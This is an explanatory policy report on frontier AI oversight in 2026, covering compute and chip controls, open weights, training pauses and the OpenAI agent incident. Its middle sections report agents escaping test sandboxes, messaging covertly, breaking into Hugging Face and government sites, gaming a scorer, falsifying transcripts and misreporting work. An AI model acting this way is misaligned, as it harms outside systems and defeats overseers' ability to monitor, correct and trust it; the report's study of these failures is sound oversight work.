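Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to limit AI development without a new law. On 28 September 2026, he asked a judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures in place (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). He also seeks to keep minors off ChatGPT and to require that the safeguards for new models be independent of the company (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

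A state court in Highlands County, part of Florida's 10th Judicial Circuit, would decide whether to grant the halt to OpenAI development that Uthmeier seeks in a lawsuit (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, so the consequences could be serious. Detecting a breach would be harder than punishing one, because the court has no inspectors and a training run in another state looks much like any other work in a data centre.

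Uthmeier argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face lends his argument some support, but a county court is a strange place to decide the question. OpenAI would probably dispute a Florida judge's power over work done elsewhere, and an order against one developer would leave its rivals free to continue. One advantage of the requested order over most of the bills in Congress is that it would cover development as well as release.

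### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its grip

The EU and Illinois both rely partly on a compute threshold to decide which models to cover. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so the danger of a model trained with a given number of operations keeps changing.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language performance had halved about every eight months. Suppose that it takes exactly 10²⁶ operations today, the Illinois threshold, to train a model that can take over a water utility's pumps. If the trend continues, the computation needed after t months is:

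C(t) = 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, the computation needed to train the same dangerous model would have halved three times, to 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a developer could train it without the Illinois law applying. After about 27 months, the model would also fall below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. Epoch's estimate is uncertain, with each halving taking roughly 5 to 14 months, so the computation needed could fall by a factor of about 3 to 28 over two years.

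A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that pose little concern, because training budgets have grown along with efficiency. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, many of them no longer near the frontier.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. A single threshold can't both examine the newest models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, and catch every model above some level of danger, because the first aim requires raising it as the frontier advances and the second requires lowering it.

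Some American drafts define the models they cover by ability instead. A bill text that Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) published in July covers any model that shows, or could be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. This avoids the drift, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and the developer will usually test it first. It probably makes sense to use computation as an easy first filter and tests for the decision, with a way to cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

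### Controlling the chips

Governments can also limit what developers build by controlling the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 25,000 chips nearly four months. That many chips and their cooling draw tens of megawatts, which is difficult to hide. More efficient training weakens this limit as well. On Epoch's trend, training the same model two years later would take only about 3,100 chips for four months.

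Since October 2022 the US has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. The rules cover chips above set levels of performance, the Commerce Department decides on licences, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Enforcement is weakest at detecting smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they would be enough for five training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

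Chip controls also change with trade policy. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would drop a Biden-era rule that would have extended controls to much of the world. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Export controls restrict which countries can get chips, so they don't limit the capabilities of AI built by a developer in California.

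Enforcing limits on how a developer uses chips it already owns would require some way to verify that use. One proposal is to check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip sold to a firm in Singapore but actually located in Shenzhen could not reply that quickly to a server in Singapore.

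The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a fuller scheme in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched the record. They would also need a register of who owns which chips, so that nobody could train on undeclared ones.

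Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips. If Norvale used 5% of its 100,000 chips for a secret training run, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing it. This assumes that every chip is on the register and that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints, and both are hard to ensure. No government has yet used such a scheme to enforce a limit on training.

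### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because every user reached the model through the company's servers. A developer that posts a model's weights for download can't do this, because anyone with the file can keep running the model and share copies.

In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people who had already downloaded the weights still had them. If the Commission ordered the recall of an openly released model, the developer could do little more than remove it from its own site and ask others to do the same.

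Users can also remove a model's safeguards once its weights are released. The filters that send Fable 5's riskier queries to a weaker model run on Anthropic's servers, and a user who held the weights could leave them out. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but users can undo it with further training. In 2023 researchers removed most of it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. For a limit to survive release, the model must therefore never have learned the dangerous material, which is the reason for filtering it out of the training data.

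Open weights let researchers study a model without asking permission, and no government can cut off customers' access overnight. According to the senators' letter, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because the safeguards on American models kept interfering. But a developer can't withdraw a model's weights after posting them, whereas it can keep a model closed and release the weights later if the model proves harmless. This is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly before posting its weights than before offering it through a website. It is also a good reason to test the model after trying to strip out its safeguards, because somebody will try to do that once the weights are public.

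### Limits that begin only at release

Most of the legal limits start when a model reaches customers. Warner's board would get access 45 days before release, and the EU's powers to withdraw and recall models apply to those on the market. The EU's Act also exempts models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. If Norvale never sold its best model and used it only to write code and design the next one, the company could stay outside most of these rules.

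Legislators chose release as the trigger because it is a public event with a date, so officials can tell whether a company complied, and because most products only begin to endanger outsiders at release. A frontier model can endanger them earlier. A thief can steal the weights of a model that has no customers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate to require more examination of models before internal deployment as well as before release. Two federal proposals address internal use, but neither would require a company to get permission before it starts using a model on its own servers. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori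 Trahan's office (2026). The Great American AI Act would require safety frameworks to cover decisions about internal use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A rule that limits AI capabilities during training would need a trigger such as the start of a large training run or a worrying test result partway through one. Because both happen in private, a regulator would need inspectors inside the company, trustworthy records from the chips, or employees willing to report what they see to enforce the rule.

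## What did outside checks find and change after the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026?

Outside investigators established much of what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. But they started after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover why nobody had stopped the agents sooner. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in. The company has since tightened its safeguards through changes it chose itself.

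### From a stray note to a break-in

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how good it is at hacking. The model runs as many separate agents in sealed-off computing environments, with some safeguards switched off to show its full ability. One test, ExploitGym, asks each agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages and get online, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model the company never planned to release.

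The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that got stuck kept looking for another way to score, and some looked for one on other companies' systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
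|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file, and others start leaving notes too | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alarm to an ExploitGym run and find the message board | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
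| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; responders find that agents had taken control of it, repair it and resume testing | The security team, whose leaders don't grasp what the message board means |
| 8–13 July | Agents rebuild the board, break into Hugging Face, run code on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | The public, but not OpenAI's part in it |
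| 19–21 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to the agents, and the company announces its involvement | Everyone |

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and probed the site as early as May, before the July break-in. OpenAI describes some of the May activity in its technical report, but has found no evidence that it was connected to the break-in.

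The 27 June decision looks worst in hindsight, because responders had found the right test and the message board two weeks before the break-in. In the on-call staff's defence, unusual network activity during a hacking test can look much like the test itself.

More than one model behaved this way. On 19 July another unreleased model, from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra, used access that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

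### How the outside review worked

OpenAI used the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its own findings. Separately, it let three researchers study the agents' behaviour: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who was on contract to METR. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

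OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had recently proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out METR's proposed questions about whether the incident fitted a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

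The three investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning each agent wrote out as it worked. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for anything else.

The original plan was a two-day visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit and gave it 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. METR revised its report substantially after each return visit. If the review had ended on schedule, its findings would probably have been partly wrong.

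METR also checked whether the new records were complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. An auditor could use the same method on almost any developer's logs without trusting the developer's description of them.

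### What METR added

METR's review found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The two reports also emphasize different reasons for the attack. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary reason. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI describes this reasoning too, but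 METR's emphasis implies that hiding the answers better would not have stopped the agents, because they already had them.

The most worrying findings for auditors concern concealment, because most proposed methods for auditing AI rely on logs. Agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These were all small experiments, and METR saw no agent succeed in erasing earlier evidence, though it could not rule this out.

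OpenAI's report covers matters that METR could not, including the missed alarms. It also disclosed that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. This supports Apollo Research's case for letting outsiders examine models partway through training. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not tasked with confirming it, so readers mostly have to take OpenAI's word for both the missed alarms and the effects of training.

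### METR's caveats and its critics

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many were longer than a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and even at that length one person would need roughly 30 years of full-time reading to finish 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

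Those agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, Sol's write-up did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught one. This arrangement would score 0 or 1 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale for independence of tools.

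OpenAI had the right to redact METR's public report and used it to limit the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had over 100. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and its investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. In a footnote, they acknowledge that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues had worried about this pressure, and it was present even though METR took no fee.

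In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, published by the AI news site Transformer, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders and accept that some of the limits may have had legitimate reasons. They object that the company that built the model chose the investigators, decided what they saw, and will decide what to do about the findings. They also quote Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

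METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, but it hardly disputes the facts behind this criticism. Cotra wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. The review looks strong as research into how agents behave, but it was a weak check on OpenAI, because the company could have refused it and the review did not examine the company's own conduct. Since July, according to The Decoder, METR has been asking companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

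### Government websites and ignored warnings

Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, did not need OpenAI's permission to investigate, because it had come across traces of the agents' activity on the open web. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a website of the US Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of impact. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state websites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

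On 25 September, the day Transluce described these findings, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. The company said the agents had seen only public information there and had changed nothing at the commission, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). Searching for public traces will miss whatever agents do inside a company, but no developer can narrow such a search or redact the result.

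Four days later The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the break-in. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (also published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). According to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security followed.

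An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). Without the full emails, outsiders can't tell how specific the warnings were, which matters because a general complaint about monitoring is easier to set aside than a report that agents are already talking to one another.

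### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether it would behave like the agents in the summer's incidents. The institute gave the model a hacking exercise and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing real was at risk. The institute also switched off the classifiers that normally block unsanctioned hacking.

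Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. It created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT firm ctsd.

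The comparison is more informative than either figure alone. It is good evidence that Astra, with the filters off, attempts such attacks more than four times as often as Sol in this kind of exercise. Astra's figure does not mean that it attacks somebody in nearly a third of real sessions, because most customers never ask for a hacking exercise and the public version has its filters on. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that results from a separate test without safeguards do not reflect performance in public use.

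After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in the set-up that ChatGPT users get, according to CyberScoop. If the same reduction applied to Astra, its rate would fall from 29.2% to about 0.3%. That would still mean nearly 3,000 attempted attacks per million hacking exercises, though other safeguards might stop some of them.

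A simulation can also overstate or understate how likely a model is to attack. A model that detects that the scenario is fake might attack because nothing is at stake, or hold back because it is being tested. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions. Both results can be accurate if the tests used different situations, which is a good reason to have more than one tester.

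Real incidents suggest that the simulated attacks are not just an artefact of the simulation. The UK institute had earlier run another hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol with its classifiers off. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. Still, this government body had let agents out of a test much as OpenAI had, so outside testing brings some of the same risks as testing by the developer.

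### What changed

After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights and delayed some training. As Astra approached release, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the reasoning of all Astra agents, including those in training and tests. It also added a behaviour check that can block a model's internal use. Later it paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

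It is hard to say how much of this was due to outsiders. OpenAI says METR's investigation informed its own analysis, but it announced many of its new safeguards on the day METR published its report, so public reaction to the report can't have prompted those. The UK institute, AISI, also changed its practices. On 1 October it described new security measures for its tests, and later that month it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets.

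In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for further details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. In September, Florida requested a court order and the Senate attempted to pass legislation.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, began an inquiry in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas reportedly cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Unlike METR, it can demand records without a developer's consent. But it is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its customers' data. The commission may therefore find it easier to act against a misleading safety claim than against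 a careless test.

Any assessment of the incident by the UN's scientific panel on AI has to rest largely on reports that OpenAI wrote or could redact.

### Which link failed

The first of the five links from access to enforcement was missing. No outside body is known to have been watching these tests when the agents began to misbehave.

People inside OpenAI found the problem, but the company failed in reporting it and deciding what to do. An internal team saw agents using the message board in May, and responders found it again in June, but the leaders who handled the outage of 5 July either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. The on-call staff let the June run continue. Executives had already put the release schedule ahead of two employees' concerns about monitoring. No outside authority could enforce anything, because none had received a finding.

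### Whether an audit would have caught it

A quick audit based mainly on documents would probably have missed the problem, because on paper the agents were isolated. An auditor who sampled records of the tests and asked which monitors had covered them would have been much more likely to find it. OpenAI already had an automated review system for its products. When the company later ran it on transcripts from the break-in, it flagged many of the dangerous actions, but it had not been running during the tests. Norvale's imaginary monitor had the same kind of gap. OpenAI's gap probably existed before the first note in May, so an audit in April could have found it.

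Catching the agents in the act would have taken more luck. The break-in began 60 days after the first request on the board, so a brief annual audit at a random time would have had about a 16% chance of falling in that period. An outside team based at OpenAI, like METR's at Anthropic, would have had all 60 days to notice the agents. It would also have known what to look for, since METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies.

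The audit's scope would also have mattered. METR's first question to OpenAI was whether the company had deployed the models internally or had only been testing them. The main model was a research prototype, so an audit limited to models that staff use in their daily work could have excluded it.

OpenAI might also have ignored the auditor. Two employees had already told its executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate, and the executives had kept to the schedule. An audit report would have been harder to ignore than an email if, as Brundage and colleagues propose, it had gone to the board and a summary had been published. An audit would plausibly have found the gap in monitoring, but it is much less certain that OpenAI would have closed it before July.

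## When do companies and governments hold capabilities back?

AI developers have mostly held models back for a few weeks at a time, on their own judgement, after something had already gone wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and cancelled a finished model. The US government briefly forced two models offline that June, but President Trump has rejected any general slowdown. Restraint is hard because a company that holds back alone can lose customers to rivals that carry on.

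### A game with two companies

Suppose Norvale and one rival have each trained a model that may be dangerous. Neither knows what the other will do when it decides whether to release its model. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each company, with Norvale's number first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Norvale holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Norvale releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

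If the rival holds back, Norvale gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If the rival releases, Norvale gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Releasing is better for Norvale either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the frontier developers.

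Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty, F, on any company that releases. Releasing is then worth 4 − F if the rival holds back and 1 − F if the rival releases. Norvale does better by holding back if 3 > 4 − F in the first case and if 0 > 1 − F in the second. Both conditions simplify to F > 1, so any penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

That assumes the regulator catches every breach. If it catches only a share p of them, the expected penalty is p × F, so F has to exceed 1/p.

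| Share of breaches caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Half | 2 |
| A quarter | 4 |
| One in twenty | 20 |

When the regulator catches a quarter of breaches, the penalty has to be larger than everything Norvale could gain by releasing alone. Better auditing lets a smaller penalty work, but neither auditing nor penalties can deter breaches without the other. Auditors would have to look for hidden breaches, such as a missing safeguard or a secret training run, because a public release is easy to spot.

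Among other things, the game leaves out that real developers meet repeatedly, which can help them cooperate without a regulator. Suppose both hold back until one of them releases, after which both release in every later round. Norvale can get 3 in every round by holding back, or 4 once by releasing and then 1 in every later round. If it values each round δ times as much as the one before, it does at least as well by holding back when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3. That condition is not demanding, but this kind of cooperation also requires each company to see what the other is doing. And a company that expects the winner of the race to stay ahead permanently will care little about later rounds.

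The payoffs may also be wrong. A model that misleads its users could embarrass the company that sells it, so releasing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Norvale would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same, and outside checks might be enough without a fine.

The game also leaves out harm to people who never bought the product, unless the company has to pay for it. If the models are harmless, an agreement between competitors to withhold them deprives customers of something useful and may break competition law.

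### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

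OpenAI cancelled the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model, although *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls this a delay. OpenAI's next flagship was a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, and no outside body ordered the company to act. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. It is not publicly known whether the board's safety committee was involved in the decision.

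Developers rarely give up a finished model for safety reasons, so OpenAI deserves credit for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. But it probably gave up less than it seems. The company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, paying customers would have disliked a model that misreported its own work, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived about seven weeks later. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. That sounds similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, and an outside reviewer could usefully ask how the company decided that only the later model met its standard.

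### Pauses in training

OpenAI had already slowed down that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that the model later released as GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then allowed the work to resume in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

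Sam Altman said that no single finding had settled the matter. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI's researchers had seen several signs of misbehaviour, of varying seriousness, while the models were improving faster than expected. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that the company had left its monitoring tools out of the hacking test because it underestimated the model.

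The slowdown placed a real burden on OpenAI, which estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. By then the company had concluded that Astra did reach that level and had strengthened its protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The top threshold in OpenAI's framework thus led to a short delay and more safeguards rather than a ban.

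In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces that pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An outside body therefore supplied some of the evidence for the pause, although Anthropic made the decision.

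Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This requirement is sensible because it ties the end of the pause to finished work rather than a date.

OpenAI again stopped training its latest models on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that the company alone judges (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

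| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, disclosed 18 August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in, and its own tests of Astra |
| Pause of several weeks, disclosed around 1 September | Anthropic | Two incidents, one in a British government test |
| Second training pause, 25 September | OpenAI | Its agents' conduct on government websites |
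| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | OpenAI | Its own alignment tests |

Outsiders learned of the first two pauses only when the companies chose to announce them. After the August announcement, some people online suspected that developers might start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, the business outlet Yicai noted in its report on OpenAI. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders could not have known if it had. Gina Neff, who runs a technology policy centre at Cambridge, dismissed OpenAI's statement as "safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak. An auditor with access to computing records could at least confirm what training stopped, when it stopped and when it started again.

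Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Verification matters in the release game because a rival can respond to a pause only if it can confirm that the pause is real.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

Leaders of both companies have asked for a slowdown covering all developers. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

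On 28 July employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both companies endorsed the letter. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research (quoted by Willison), but doesn't say when anyone should use them. The signatories said that intense competitive pressure prevents any developer from slowing down alone.

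The calls grew more specific in September. OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to pausing voluntarily alongside its rivals, but thought it might be hard to get them to agree, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

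In the game, a company that prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1 but fears getting 0 would say the same things. That makes the calls believable, but a company that makes them gives up nothing until its rivals agree. OpenAI may also have had less to lose than usual from a break in training, because it was short of computing power at the time and had temporarily stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. Still, Altman and Amodei have made it harder for their companies to oppose a binding rule later, which helps whoever drafts one.

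### Promises with exceptions

Companies' written promises to hold capabilities back have become weaker. In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Later versions weakened that commitment.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Main exception |
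|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it lacked the safeguards its policy required for a model's level of danger | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | When it could provide neither the required safeguards nor adequate temporary ones | It might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
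| 3.0, February 2026 | When its leaders think both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | In a close race, it doesn't promise to stop alone |

Anthropic said it made the 2026 change partly because its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because governments had moved slowly. It also said that the safeguards it had planned for the most dangerous models, especially against theft by a hostile state, were probably beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. In return, the company promised regular public reports on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases. One result was METR's published criticism of the February 2026 report.

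The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy amounted to a promise to hold back regardless of what rivals did. The third makes that promise only when Anthropic is ahead, which is when it has the least to lose by stopping. If two developers both made this conditional promise and were level, or each believed the other was ahead, neither would have to stop, and that is probably when they would be most tempted to cut corners.

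Weakening the policy still had some merit. A promise that a company will break under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it, and Anthropic at least published the weaker version before it needed the exception. The company then paused training in the summer of 2026, which shows it can do more than its policy requires. But nobody can make it do so again, because California's fines for breaking a published framework don't stop a developer from weakening the framework first.

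OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

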